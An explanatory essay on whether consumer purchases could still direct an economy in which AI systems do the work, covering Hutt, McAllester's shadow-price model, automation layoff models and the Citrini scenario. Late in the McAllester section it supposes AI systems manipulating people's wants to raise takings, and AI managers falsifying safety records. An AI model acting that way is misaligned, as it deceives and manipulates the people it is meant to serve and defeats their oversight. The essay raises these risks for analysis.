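# Can consumer spending keep humans steering an economy run by AI?

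## What does it mean for consumers to steer an economy?

Consumer sovereignty is the claim that consumers' purchases determine what an economy produces. Economists often add a second claim, that consumers are the best judges of their own welfare. The idea dates back at least to 1776, when Adam Smith called consumption the sole purpose of production. The English economist William Harold Hutt popularized the phrase in the 1930s.

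Hutt and his contemporaries had in mind economies in which people did the work, ran the firms and spent what they earned. In an AI-run economy, AI systems would do nearly all the work and make most decisions about production and investment. Such an economy might still have shops, prices and customers, but it is much less clear whether the customers would have any say over its direction. That depends on the steps by which a purchase leads to production.

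### From the shop to the factory

Suppose a coffee roaster sells 1,000 bags a week at $10 each, and each bag costs $8 to make. The profit is $2,000 a week. Then more people start buying the coffee. Shops run out and reorder, but the roaster's one machine is already at full capacity, so the price rises to $12 and profit doubles to $4,000 a week.

At that point, a second machine looks worth buying. If it costs $100,000 and can roast another 300 bags a week, it pays for itself in a little over three years at the old price and in about nineteen months at the new one. So the roaster buys it, or a competitor does. As the extra bags reach the shops, the price drifts back down, so the machine takes longer than nineteen months to pay off. People end up with more of the coffee than before, at close to the old price.

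The effect also reaches the roaster's suppliers. The roaster needs more beans, sacks, electricity and deliveries, and the firm that builds roasting machines needs more steel. Economists call this derived demand, which is demand for an input that exists only because buyers want what the input helps to make. Refusing to buy matters as much as buying, because if coffee drinkers lose interest, the price falls, the second machine stands idle and the steel goes to some other use.

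A purchase shows the roaster what sells and provides the money to make more of it. Economists have a formal model in which prices do both for every good at once, but the coffee example is enough to show what the process needs: buyers with money, wants that come from those buyers, and a roaster who cares about profit.

### Hutt's definition and its two claims

Hutt taught commerce at the University of Cape Town and set out the idea in his book *Economists and the Public* (1936). *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty* (Desmarais-Tremblay, 2020) quotes his definition, under which a consumer is sovereign as long as he has not, as a citizen, handed over to political institutions "for authoritarian use" the influence he has through his "power to demand (or to refrain from demanding)". The definition is odd because it is more about the state than about shops. L. M. Fraser,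 who reviewed the book for *The Economic Journal*, wrote that he had been unable to understand what the term meant. Hutt focused on the state because he was arguing against central planning and, behind it, the dictatorships of the 1930s.

Hutt wrote, in a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2016), "As a 'consumer', each directs. As a 'producer', each obeys." A baker takes orders from customers in the morning and gives them to the shoemaker in the afternoon. Hutt's case for letting consumers rule rested partly on this symmetry, because nobody could complain of serving consumers when everybody was one. An AI-run economy would break the symmetry. People would still direct, if they could, but they would no longer obey as producers, and the AI systems doing the work would not be customers themselves.

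Hutt was also drawing on a comparison between buying and voting that was already some decades old. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises had written of a democracy in which every penny is a ballot paper and consumers can withdraw the producers' mandate at any moment. Hutt knew that unequal wealth was the comparison's greatest weakness. He suggested in a 1932 letter, which Desmarais-Tremblay found in the archives, that market outcomes had all the validity of a ballot, "excluding the complication of unequal distribution of wealth".

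Consumers can control production without knowing what is good for them, and they can know what is good for them without controlling production. According to Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, Hutt gave only passing attention to consumers' welfare and cared mainly about who holds power in a free society. He complained about the "appalling taste" of his day but still thought people should have what they wanted.

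Consumers can control production without choosing in their own interest, even as they themselves see it. For example, sellers who compete to supply a drug to people who wish they could stop buying it respond to purchases just as a coffee roaster does. The encyclopedia entry *Consumer Sovereignty* describes the reverse case, in which an authority decides for itself what to produce and then sells the output at whatever prices clear the shelves. Shoppers may judge perfectly which of the available goods are best for them, but their choices change only the prices and have no effect on what the authority plans to produce next year.

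So people who buy foolishly may still have power over production, and being content with what they buy is not evidence that they have it. The second point matters more here because an AI-run economy could plausibly make people very content.

### Who buys what an economy makes

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the starting point for measuring how much of an economy responds to consumers today. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, a page of the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives the official definition as the market value of the goods and services that labour and property in the United States produce. Adding up every sale would count the same coffee beans three times, because the farmer, the roaster and the shop each sell them. Statisticians avoid this by counting only final demand, which is spending on goods for their own sake or to add to capital. It excludes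 inputs that a firm uses up in making something else.

Household purchases count as consumption, and business purchases of equipment, such as the roaster's new machine, count as investment. Government purchases and exports make up the rest of GDP, and statisticians subtract imports because they were made abroad.

US consumer spending ran at an annual rate of $22.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Personal Consumption Expenditures (PCEC)*. GDP ran at $33.0 trillion, according to the copy of the official series in Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*. Consumer spending was therefore 67.6% of GDP, and its share in each of the previous four quarters was between 67.4% and 67.6%. These are first estimates. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the accounts, has since revised third-quarter GDP up slightly, but this changes the share by no more than about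 a tenth of a percentage point.

The human spending share is similar to that figure, but it is the fraction of an economy's *net* output that people buy for their own use. Net output is what remains after replacing worn-out buildings and machines. GDP includes those replacements, so consumption is a larger fraction of net output than of GDP.

The accounts class investment, such as the roasting machine, as final demand in the year the roaster buys it, whether or not anyone ever drinks the coffee. But the roaster's demand for the machine is also derived, from a guess about future coffee drinkers. An investment boom might therefore mean that firms are preparing to serve people later, or that production is starting to serve something other than people, and the totals would be the same in either case. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) attributes the quarter's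 faster growth mainly to investment and a recovery in government spending. That alone doesn't show that consumers are losing influence, since most firms that invest still expect to earn the money back from people, directly or indirectly.

### Where the money comes from

The accounts count household spending the same way wherever the money came from. Most households get it from wages. Some comes from owning things, such as shares or a flat to let, and some is transfer income, which people receive without working for it or owning an asset that yields it. Unemployment benefit is one example, and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would be another. A transfer adds nothing to GDP when it arrives, but when the recipient buys coffee with it, the roaster cannot tell it from a wage. The consumption share could therefore in principle stay at 68% even if the source of the money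 changed completely.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts an argument about AI from where consumers get their money. It compares US consumer spending, at around 70% of GDP, with payments to labour, at around 60%, a share it describes as remarkably stable for over a century. The 2026 data put consumption a little lower, and the labour figure is a long-run share, not an estimate for 2026. The two figures need not match, because people save part of their wages and also spend income from profits and benefits. *Gradual Disempowerment* concludes from them that people have mostly been producing for other people, and argues that consumers have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work.

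In their view, earlier machines left that link intact because each one either made workers more productive or took over a narrow task, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people free to move to harder work. AI may compete with people across nearly all cognitive work, including those harder jobs. Firms that keep people involved in the work would be outcompeted by firms that do not, since an AI system works without rest and a company can copy it for the price of the computing power. Workers and employers who see this coming would invest less in training, which would make workers even easier to replace. If AI labour does replace human labour, money no longer goes mainly to workers by default, and household spending power falls unless there is redistribution on an unprecedented scale.

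The words "by default" matter because many people already spend without working. A retired teacher's coffee purchases affect the price as much as a barista's do. In a 1964 passage at This Is Common Sense's *W. H. Hutt*, Hutt gives control of the economy to "income receivers as a whole", without asking where their income comes from. But the teacher's pension comes largely out of somebody's wages, past or present. In an economy that needs nobody's work, people would have to own the productive assets or depend on someone's decision to pay them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership, redistribution or a basic income might keep people comfortable. But they worry that people could be rich by today's standards and still lose their relative influence, or in the worse case struggle to afford land and energy that AI systems can use more profitably.

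They add that people also steer the economy through their work, by striking, refusing to work in certain industries, and making countless small judgements on the job. People lose this influence when they lose their jobs. Consumer spending alone would then have to do the steering that spending and labour now do together, while AI systems were also choosing suppliers for firms and recommending products to households.

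### Steering, and what it requires

Consumers can be well supplied without steering the economy. If an airline notices that many passengers on a long flight choose pasta over chicken, it will load more pasta next time. The passengers get the dinner they want, but their choice of meal doesn't affect where the plane goes.

People steer an economy through their spending when a change in what they choose to buy, made for their own reasons, would lastingly change what firms produce and build, even if those firms would prefer not to change. This is stricter than asking whether people's wants are satisfied. The *Consumer Sovereignty* entry says an authority could learn people's preferences by questionnaire and direct resources to meet them, and it counts this as consumer sovereignty without free choice. Under the definition used here, those people are supplied with what they want but do not steer,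 unless they have some way to make the authority keep asking. A patient who leaves treatment to a doctor has more control than they do, because the patient can find another doctor. The entry's television viewer, who believes he votes for programmes by watching them, has less control than he thinks, because the sponsor who pays for the programmes is responding to sales of the sponsor's product.

Consumers can also steer only part of an economy. For example, their spending might determine which coffees supermarkets sell but have no effect on how much of a country's electricity goes to data centres.

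Three conditions have to hold for spending to give people this kind of influence. One is that people account for a large enough share of total spending. *Consumer Sovereignty* gives the textbook account, in which consumers know what they want and express it through purchases, and producers adapt. This account takes consumers' purchasing power as given, which is no longer safe when AI does the work. No particular percentage marks the point where people lose their influence. With a small share, they could still steer the industries that serve them, but they could do little to stop other buyers from outbidding those industries for land, energy and materials. The distribution of spending among people also matters, because their combined share could be large even if a handful of owners did all the spending.

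People's choices must also be their own, though they need not be free of all influence, since nobody's are. Hutt accepted that other people mould everyone's tastes. His contemporary Frederic Benham was untroubled by advertising, arguing that a monarch whose slaves cajole him "remains a monarch none the less". That is reasonable if the monarch can hear other advice and send the flatterer away. It is less convincing if producers largely create the wants they satisfy, as the economist John Kenneth Galbraith later argued they do, because producers would then be shaping the purchases that are supposed to guide them. Benham's view would be much harder to defend for an AI system that knew each customer well enough to create wants one person at a time than it is for a billboard.

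The remaining condition is that producers respond to what consumers want. Hutt did not think this would happen by itself, and wanted a strong state to enforce competition and break up cartels. The Mises Institute's *The Concept of Consumers' Sovereignty* objects to the metaphor because producers must satisfy consumers to earn money, but choose for themselves how much money to pursue. Human business owners mostly use that freedom to accept a lower income in exchange for more agreeable work, and the need to make a living limits how much income they can give up. An AI-run firm might pursue profit more single-mindedly than any person, which would give customers more influence over it than they have over a human-run firm. But customers would have very little influence over a firm that could get its electricity, chips and land without selling anything to people, either directly or through other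 firms.

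## How would purchases direct production that no human manages?

McAllester (2026), a computer scientist, makes the strongest case that spending could still steer an economy no human manages. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* considers an economy in which machines do all the manufacturing and management, and people are only customers. If AI systems set production to maximise the value of what people buy, at the prices people will pay, then purchases work like votes on what to make. McAllester treats this responsiveness to purchases as a form of alignment with human values.

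His mathematics comes from Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet mathematician who shared the 1975 Nobel prize in economics. In the late 1930s, Kantorovich developed a method for getting the most from a factory's machines, now called linear programming. It finds the highest possible value of some total, such as output, given limits on other simple sums, such as the hours of machine time or units of electricity used.

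### Processes, endowments and prices

McAllester describes production as a list of processes, each of which works like a recipe. A baking process, for example, uses a fixed amount of flour and electricity per loaf. It can run at any rate from zero upwards, and doubling the rate doubles its inputs and outputs. The economy also has an endowment, a supply of natural resources, such as land, that no process has to make.

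What remains of each good for people to consume is the endowment, plus what the processes make, minus what they use up:

xᵢ = endowmentᵢ + Σₖ zₖ (outₖᵢ − inₖᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the amount of good i that remains, zₖ is the rate at which process k runs, and outₖᵢ and inₖᵢ are the amounts of good i that process k makes and uses at a rate of one. A plan is feasible if no xᵢ is negative, because processes cannot use more of a good than there is.

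McAllester calls a good external if people buy any that production doesn't use up, and internal if production uses all of it. His example of an internal good is an engine that goes into cars and is never sold in a shop.

He assumes each external good is priced so that people buy exactly the amount on offer. The economy's objective is to maximise consumption weighted by those prices. Internal goods, such as electricity or engines, have no consumer price, so he sets theirs to zero. They still have value, but it comes from the mathematics in another way.

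### Loaves and games

An invented economy has 90 units of electricity a day and two products, bread and video games. A loaf takes one unit of electricity and a game takes two. People will pay less for either product when there is more of it. With *b* loaves on sale, each sells for $10 − 0.1*b*, and with *g* games, each sells for $20 − 0.2*g*. Nobody buys electricity directly, so it is an internal good.

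Suppose the AI systems use all the electricity to make 40 loaves and 25 games. Loaves sell for $6 and games for $15. Baking two fewer loaves would free enough electricity for one more game, replacing about $12 of bread with a game worth about $15, so the systems make the swap. They keep swapping until they make 30 loaves, which sell for $7, and 30 games, which sell for $14. Two loaves are now worth the same as one game, so a swap in either direction would gain nothing.

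This is McAllester's condition for an optimal plan: no small feasible change would increase the value of what people get, measured at current prices. In symbols, Σ pᵢ dxᵢ ≤ 0 for every such change, where pᵢ is a price and dxᵢ a small change in quantity. In the example, a unit of electricity must earn the same in both uses, so 10 − 0.1*b* must equal half of 20 − 0.2*g*. That makes *b* equal to *g*, and 90 units of electricity are enough for 30 of each.

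Now people want more bread, and will pay $13 − 0.1*b* for a loaf. At first there are only 30 loaves, so the price jumps to $10. A unit of electricity earns $10 in the bakery and $7 in the games factory, so the AI systems move electricity to the bakery until a unit earns the same in both. That happens when the bakery makes 50 loaves, which sell for $8 each, and the factory makes 20 games, which sell for $16 each. People have 20 more loaves because they were willing to pay more for bread, and no human manager took part.

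### The value of something nobody buys

At the first optimum, one more unit of electricity would make another loaf or half a game, and either would be worth $7. This $7 is the shadow price of electricity, the value that the optimisation assigns to one more unit of a scarce input that no consumer buys directly. When people's taste for bread grows, the shadow price rises to $8.

Once electricity has a price, the economy no longer needs a planner who can see all of it. A bakery that uses one $7 unit of electricity per loaf and sells the loaf for $7 breaks even, as does a games firm that pays $14 for electricity and charges $14. An old oven that needed 1.5 units per loaf would lose $3.50 on each one, so its owner would leave it off. A new oven that needed only 0.8 units would make $1.40 per loaf. That profit would be a sign that the plan could be better, and bakers would keep installing new ovens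 until it disappeared, at about 42 loaves selling for $5.76 each.

McAllester derives the general result from the standard conditions for an optimum under constraints. A feasible plan is optimal, in his sense, if and only if every internal good can have a shadow price λᵢ, zero or higher, such that each running process breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. For a running process this means

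Σᵢ (pᵢ + λᵢ)(outₖᵢ − inₖᵢ) = 0

and for an idle one the sum is zero or negative. The intuition is that if a running process made a profit at these prices, its output would be worth more than its inputs were worth elsewhere, so running it faster would improve the plan. If it made a loss, running it slower would. An idle process cannot run any slower, which is why it may be loss-making on paper. The harder part of the proof is that one set of shadow prices works for every process at once.

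Someone still earns money when production breaks even. At the first optimum, shoppers spend $210 on loaves and $420 on games, and all $630 goes to whoever owns the 90 units of electricity. Whether the shoppers can afford to buy again the next day depends on who owns that electricity.

Through shadow prices, a purchase also affects production that shoppers never see. A generator that uses $7.50 of other inputs for each unit of electricity is not worth running at first, but becomes so once people want more bread. This is the same derived demand that linked the coffee drinker to the steel in the roasting machine, and it works even if software calculates every price between the shop and the power station.

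### The same mathematics without consumers

Kantorovich developed his method to assign work to machines, not to respond to shoppers. According to Gardner (1990), in *L. V. Kantorovich*, engineers from the Soviet Plywood Trust asked him in 1937 how to peel as much wood as possible, in fixed proportions, using eight machines on five kinds of wood. In his 1939 report, translated as *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (1960), Kantorovich estimated that the ordinary method would take around a billion trials. He instead gave each product a number, assigned each machine to the product that scored highest on it, and raised the number of any product that was falling behind.

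Those numbers, which he called resolving multipliers, are shadow prices. Raising one until another machine switches over works much like a shortage pushing up a price. *Soviet Mathematics and Economic Theory in the Past Century* (2024) reports that he regarded the role of prices as his major contribution to economics. As Gardner summarises the insight, an optimal plan is inseparable from its prices, even if the planner writes it entirely in quantities.

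However, the state chose the proportions. Kantorovich contrasted a capitalist owner, who makes whatever sells at the best price, with a Soviet enterprise, which had to fulfil the state plan for each kind of product. If a planner in the bread-and-games economy orders equal numbers of each, the economy produces 30 loaves and 30 games, electricity has a shadow price, and every process breaks even in the planner's accounts. A visitor could not tell this economy from McAllester's. But when people begin to want more bread, only the price changes, as with the authority described earlier. A loaf goes from $7 to $10, but the bakery still makes 30 loaves the next day.

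So prices and break-even firms are not evidence that consumers are steering, because the same mathematics would work just as efficiently for a state plan or an AI system's goals. People steer McAllester's economy because its objective includes the prices they pay, and he accepts that keeping the economy aligned with that objective as it changes is a basic design problem.

### One planner or many firms

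McAllester concludes that central optimisation is essentially equivalent to a free market in which agents pursue profit. If so, consumers would have the same influence whether one AI system ran the whole economy or millions of AI firms competed.

For a single seller, this holds only if the seller ignores its own power over prices. McAllester's condition values each small change at current prices. A small bakery behaves this way because one more loaf from it barely affects the price of bread. If one system sold all the bread, each extra loaf would lower the price of the rest. If that system maximised total takings, it would respond to the new demand by making 40 loaves and 25 games, which would bring in $735. The competitive output of 50 loaves and 20 games would bring in $720. People would therefore get 10 extra loaves instead of 20. Before tastes changed, both rules gave 30 of each, so a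 regulator who looked only at output would have seen no difference.

The two arrangements also require different knowledge. The economist Oskar Lange proposed in the 1930s that planners could find the right prices by trial and error, raising them for shortages and cutting them for surpluses. Friedrich Hayek objected that the relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of people, changes constantly and is often hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this objection because it can record know-how that used to exist only in people's heads, and a central office can then process far more of it. One of their examples is Mrs. Fields Cookies, where a computer system at headquarters in the 1980s used live forecasts of customer traffic to tell each shop when to mix dough and which varieties to bake, so customers were already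 directing production with little help from the shop's manager.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could equally give a local restaurant owner the forecasting tools that only a headquarters has had. Simulations have not settled whether planners or markets do better. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, compared a planner with two kinds of market in artificial economies of 150 sectors, and the planner did much better in every economy. But he warns that the design favoured the planner, which could use a table of which industries supply which, while the market's firms could not. In a typical run, about 40% of sectors also had no firms.

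Even a very capable planner might need shops. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) argues that planners cannot learn people's true preferences unless people choose within a binding budget, which requires prices, and that no amount of computing power removes this limit. In a survey, most people would say they want more bread and more games, but a shopper who gives up two loaves for a game shows that they value the game more than the loaves. The paper presents its claim as an argument, not a theorem, and says that a way of revealing preferences without a binding budget would refute it. AI that predicts what people will buy may be a step toward such a method, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that predictions are less accurate when tastes are highly idiosyncratic.

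This is a good reason to expect an AI planner to keep tracking what people buy, but a weaker reason to expect it to obey them, since it can learn what people want from their purchases and still decide how much of the electricity to use to provide it.

A small shop in San Francisco shows how the need to respond to purchases can weaken. An AI agent called Luna chooses the products and sets the prices at Andon Market, according to Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Two people do the physical work, and Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs, the company behind the experiment, employs them directly and guarantees their pay. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reported that the shop was losing money by September 2026. A loss-making process shuts down in McAllester's optimum, but a real one can keep running as long as somebody covers the losses.

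### What the prices leave out

A plan meets McAllester's condition when no small change could improve it, given today's technology and prices. He notes that such a plan may not be the best one, and some of what the condition leaves out matters a good deal to consumers.

The test misses the value of goods that nobody has yet put on sale. Suppose people would pay $9 a unit for electricity to heat their homes, but no firm offers it. Electricity is then an internal good with a consumer price of zero, and producing 30 loaves and 30 games still passes the test, even though moving a unit of electricity from the bakery to a cold house would raise the value it produces from $7 to $9. Shoppers can't bid for a good until someone guesses that they want it and tries selling it. In an AI-run economy, an AI system would have to do this.

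Fixed costs cause a different problem. Gardner points out that Kantorovich's result extends to a whole economy only if production possibilities are convex, which roughly means that a mixture of two workable plans is also workable. A product that needs a large outlay before the first copy doesn't meet this condition. If designing the game takes 20 units of electricity, the best plan that includes games makes about 23 of each product, and people value it more than a plan with bread alone. But the price of a game, about $15.33, covers only the electricity used to make each copy. It doesn't cover the electricity used for the design, worth about $153 at the shadow price, so a system that shuts down every loss-making firm would stop making games. *Crisis without Collapse* adds that fixed costs are typical of the industries a plan would most need to get right. Software and new medicines also have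 high fixed costs. Real firms cover these costs by charging more than the cost of a copy, which departs from the break-even result.

The objective also counts dollars, so it has the weakness Hutt saw in comparing purchases with votes. If bread is $7, a person with only $6 for dinner goes without, while a richer person can buy an extra loaf to feed ducks. McAllester says that poor people's needs are more pressing and perhaps deserve more weight, and that prices would be a better guide if everyone had the same basic income. He also points out that people in poor health have different needs, so equal incomes would not fix everything. His model assumes that the final buyers are human, but machine buyers with enough money could outbid them for the electricity.

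Fernández Salguero lists other things that prices do not automatically take into account, including rights, public goods and environmental costs. In the example, suppose smoke from the bakery does $3 of harm to the neighbours for every loaf. With that harm counted, the best plan would be 10 loaves and 40 games, but the systems would still make 30 of each because prices leave the harm out. Prices can also leave out benefits. A flood wall protects every house behind it whether or not the owner pays, so no firm can sell it house by house, and without a market price it counts for nothing in the objective. A government could tax the smoke and order the wall, and the system would respond to both, but voters or officials would be doing that part of the steering.

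Prices also reveal little about how firms make things. The model represents a process only as a list of inputs and outputs. If the AI managers of one bakery falsify its safety records, its bread sells for the same price as everyone else's until buyers find out. A trustworthy label can help by making "bread from an inspected bakery" a separate product with its own price, though buyers then depend on the inspector. Some decisions have no corresponding product. For example, people can't show by buying bread whether they want AI firms to build more powerful successors.

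McAllester warns that an automated pursuit of his objective might have "alignment vulnerabilities", but does not describe one. A serious one can be inferred from his model, though he does not make this claim. In the model, people's wants are given and the AI systems choose only how fast each process runs. Real AI systems would also write the advertisements and recommend the products, so Galbraith's worry about producers who create the wants they satisfy would apply to them.

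Demand for bread could have risen because people got hungrier or because an AI system persuaded them to want more. Either way, total takings rise from $630 to $720. The economy would need 120 units of electricity, a third more than it has, to reach $720 without changing anyone's wants. If persuasion costs less than the extra power stations, a system that maximises takings will choose persuasion. People who already spend all of a fixed income cannot be persuaded to spend more in total, but each firm could still gain by drawing their money away from other firms.

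Designers could try to prevent this by recording what people wanted at the start and requiring the systems to follow that record. But people's wants also change for good reasons, and McAllester points out that the system must measure prices repeatedly because they shift as production changes. Each measurement gives the system another chance to influence the result. How much it could gain that way depends on how far AI can change what people want, and the model treats those wants as fixed.

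## Does the need for customers hold back automation?

Shoppers in McAllester's economy can direct production only while they have money. According to a popular argument, businesses would make sure they did, because machines don't buy groceries or cars, and firms that replaced all their workers would run out of customers. If the threat of losing customers stopped firms from replacing workers, people would keep their wages, and some influence over production, without government action.

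Firms as a group need buyers. But each firm decides for itself whom to lay off, and most of the spending its former workers cut would have gone to other firms.

### Robots that buy no cars

People who make this argument often tell a story in which Henry Ford II shows the union leader Walter Reuther around a highly automated car factory in the 1960s. Ford asks how Reuther will get the robots to pay union dues, and Reuther asks how Ford will get them to buy his cars.

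In *Quote in the News*, O'Toole (2014), who researches quotations for the website Quote Investigator, corrects most of the details. Reuther did say he had such an exchange, but in the early 1950s and with a company official he did not name. The earliest trace O'Toole has found comes from a union conference on automation in November 1954.

Reuther, who led the United Auto Workers, did not rely on firms to keep automation from going too far, though people now repeat the line as if it showed that firms never could. His Toronto speech in *Peace, Freedom, Social Justice* (Reuther, 1955) described automation as a second industrial revolution, in which machines replace human judgment as well as muscle. He said that people would benefit from it only if "greater productive power" stayed in balance with "greater purchasing power". His union had just won the principle of a guaranteed annual wage for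 more than a million workers, which managers had fought.

### Why each firm automates anyway

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, turn Reuther's question into a model. They find that competing firms would lay off too many people even if every firm knew exactly what would happen to its sales.

The model has N identical firms in one industry. Each firm has a fixed number of tasks, with one worker on each, and chooses what fraction of the tasks, α, to hand over to AI. Some tasks are harder to automate than others, so each additional task costs more to automate than the last.

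In the illustrative case, AI costs 30% of the wage. If the wage is $100 a day, replacing a worker saves $70 (*s* in the model). New work or benefits replace 30% of the worker's lost income, leaving the worker $70 a day poorer. Workers spend half their income on this industry's products, so the industry loses $35 of sales, which is the demand loss per automated task (ℓ).

If five firms share the market equally, the firm that laid off the worker loses only a fifth of that $35, or $7. It comes out $63 ahead, before the cost of installing the AI, and its four rivals lose $28 between them. The sales that rivals lose because of one firm's layoffs are a demand externality. In 1943, the economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan described a similar effect in the opposite direction, in which one new factory creates demand for others, so a poor country might need to build many at once.

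The cost of automating one more task is *k*α, where *k* measures how quickly tasks get harder. Each firm keeps going until that cost uses up its own gain:

*k*α = *s* − ℓ/N, so α = (*s* − ℓ/N)/*k*

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of sales:

*k*α = *s* − ℓ, so α = (*s* − ℓ)/*k*

With *k* at $100, five separate firms each automate 63% of their tasks, while firms acting together would automate 35%. The first rate is 1.8 times the second, and this ratio is the same for any *k* high enough to keep both rates below 100%. With very many firms, each one's share of the lost sales is close to zero, so each automates 70% of its tasks. This is twice the cooperative rate, the doubling that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report. A monopolist would also automate 35%, because all the lost sales would be its own.

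Foreseeing the lost sales doesn't stop a firm from laying people off, because it loses sales when its rivals do so whether or not it does the same. By holding back, it would only give up its own savings. An agreement to hold back would fail for the same reason unless someone could enforce it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Block, a payments company that cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, went ahead even though he expected layoffs to be widespread, saying at the time that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

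The popular argument holds in one part of the model, where there are very few firms and AI is not much cheaper than people. Suppose a worker earns $100 a day, AI costs $60, and laid-off workers find no other income and would have spent their whole wage on the industry's products. Replacing a worker then saves the firm $40 but reduces the industry's sales by $100. With two firms, each would lose $50 in sales, which is more than the $40 saved, so neither would automate. With three, each would lose only about $33, so all of them would automate, and they would replace everyone if every task were equally easy to automate. The industry would then be $60 a day worse off for each worker replaced. If AI cost almost nothing, the need for customers would not stop firms from automating in any market with two or more competitors.

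Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for industries in which profits fall during mass layoffs, but accept that layoffs are not yet large enough to show this. Even if they were, the damage could be hard to spot. In the five-firm example, automation still raises each firm's profit by about $2 per task a day, when cooperation would have raised it by about $6. An observer would see layoffs and slightly higher profits, as with any successful cost-cutting.

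### Basic income and an automation tax

In the model, a basic income gives people money to spend, which raises every firm's sales but does not change how much the firms automate. People receive the same payment whether or not they have a job, so a firm that lays off one more worker still saves $70 and still loses $7. The five firms automate 63% of their tasks with or without the basic income. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that this result applies to the payment they modelled, not necessarily to every kind of basic income.

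In the model, payments that go only to laid-off workers raise the share of lost income that gets replaced. If they replaced all of it, the industry would lose no sales to layoffs. The gap between the two rates would then close because both would rise to 70%, the cooperative rate from 35% and the separate rate from 63%. Such payments would make layoffs less harmful to other firms but wouldn't reduce their number. Retraining that leads to equally well-paid work would have the same effect, though Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that it would be enough, since workers who lost their jobs in the past suffered large, lasting drops in earnings.

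They conclude that only a tax on each automated task fully corrects the problem. With five firms, the right tax is $28, which is how much each layoff reduces the other four firms' sales. The tax lowers a firm's gain from replacing a worker from $63 to $35, so the firm stops automating at 35%, the level the firms would choose together. The government could spend the revenue on retraining. It would have to measure how much each firm automates, perhaps from payrolls and purchasing records, and some firms might move the work abroad.

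The tax would do less for people in an AI-run economy, because it is meant to bring firms to the automation rate that maximises their combined profits, and that rate could be 100%. Suppose tasks get harder more slowly, so that *k* is $30. Automating even the hardest task then costs $30 and gains the industry $35. A monopolist would automate everything, and so would five separate firms, with or without the $28 tax. Nobody in the industry would have a job, but there would be no excess automation for the tax to correct.

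### Where the savings go

The result changes if workers would have spent much more of their lost wages in the industry. If every layoff cost the firms $100 in sales and saved them only $70, together they would prefer to keep everyone. This is closer to a whole economy, where workers mostly spend in one industry the wages they don't spend in another. It is also the best version of the popular argument, but it assumes that the owners never spend the $70.

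The basic model assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this in an extension and find that owners' spending narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If owners in the illustrative case spend half their profits in the industry, just as workers spend half their wages there, five firms behave as three would in the basic model, automating at about 1.7 times the cooperative rate instead of 1.8. The gap closes completely only if owners spend all their profits in the industry. But what they spend elsewhere can benefit other industries. If a carmaker's owner spends the savings from automation on holidays, hotels gain customers even though the carmaker doesn't.

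In the model, output stays the same despite the lost sales, and the price falls until buyers take everything. Suppose each of the five firms has 100 tasks, each task makes one unit a day, and people outside the industry spend $35,000 a day on its products. Before automation, a unit sells for $120, and the industry's workers buy 208 of the 500 units. After the firms automate 63% of the tasks, the price drops to about $98. The workers, including those laid off, then buy 143 units, and the outsiders buy the other 357.

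The factories produce as much as before, so there is no slump. But even at the lower price, the workers buy almost a third less than they did, and the outsiders buy correspondingly more. The workers' share of spending on the industry's products falls from 42% to 29%. If the two groups want different things, the firms now have more reason to make what the outsiders want.

### "Ghost GDP"

In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research brought the argument to a much larger audience with *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), written with the investor Alap Shah. The essay is written as a memo from June 2028, in which US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak. Citrini calls it "a scenario, not a prediction", but Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that it was partly responsible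 for that week's fall in the stock market.

In the scenario, companies lay off office workers and use some of the savings to buy more AI. The workers spend less, so companies that sell to them lose revenue and cut costs by buying still more AI. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and newcomers like her push down pay for people already doing such work. Because the layoffs hit high earners, who account for a large share of consumer spending, a 2% fall in white-collar employment reduces discretionary spending by 3–4%.

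Citrini Research argues that falling sales give companies a reason to use more AI. In its example, a company cuts its annual spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its AI budget quadruples, but its total costs fall by $15 million. Citrini describes the same trap as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, but adds borrowing and a stock market.

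Citrini Research uses "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. That description can't be literally true, because the accounts match output with income. If a data centre does the work of 10,000 office workers, the money that used to pay them goes to someone else, such as the data centre's owners and suppliers, or stays with customers who pay lower prices.

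Flight (2026), in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, replied for the trading firm Citadel Securities two days after the essay appeared. He pointed out that unemployment was 4.28% and that job postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. Those figures are reasonable evidence that the spiral had not begun, but weak evidence about 2028. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports his more general objection that the scenario needs wages to collapse and owners to spend none of their income. In reality, owners would spend their profits, reinvest them or pay tax on them.

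Citrini Research's own story supports him on this. Its companies put record profits into AI, and the largest cloud companies still spend $150–200 billion a quarter on data centres during the crisis. That money pays for chips, turbines and construction work. The essay later makes a more defensible claim, that the output still exists but the money no longer passes through households on its way back to firms.

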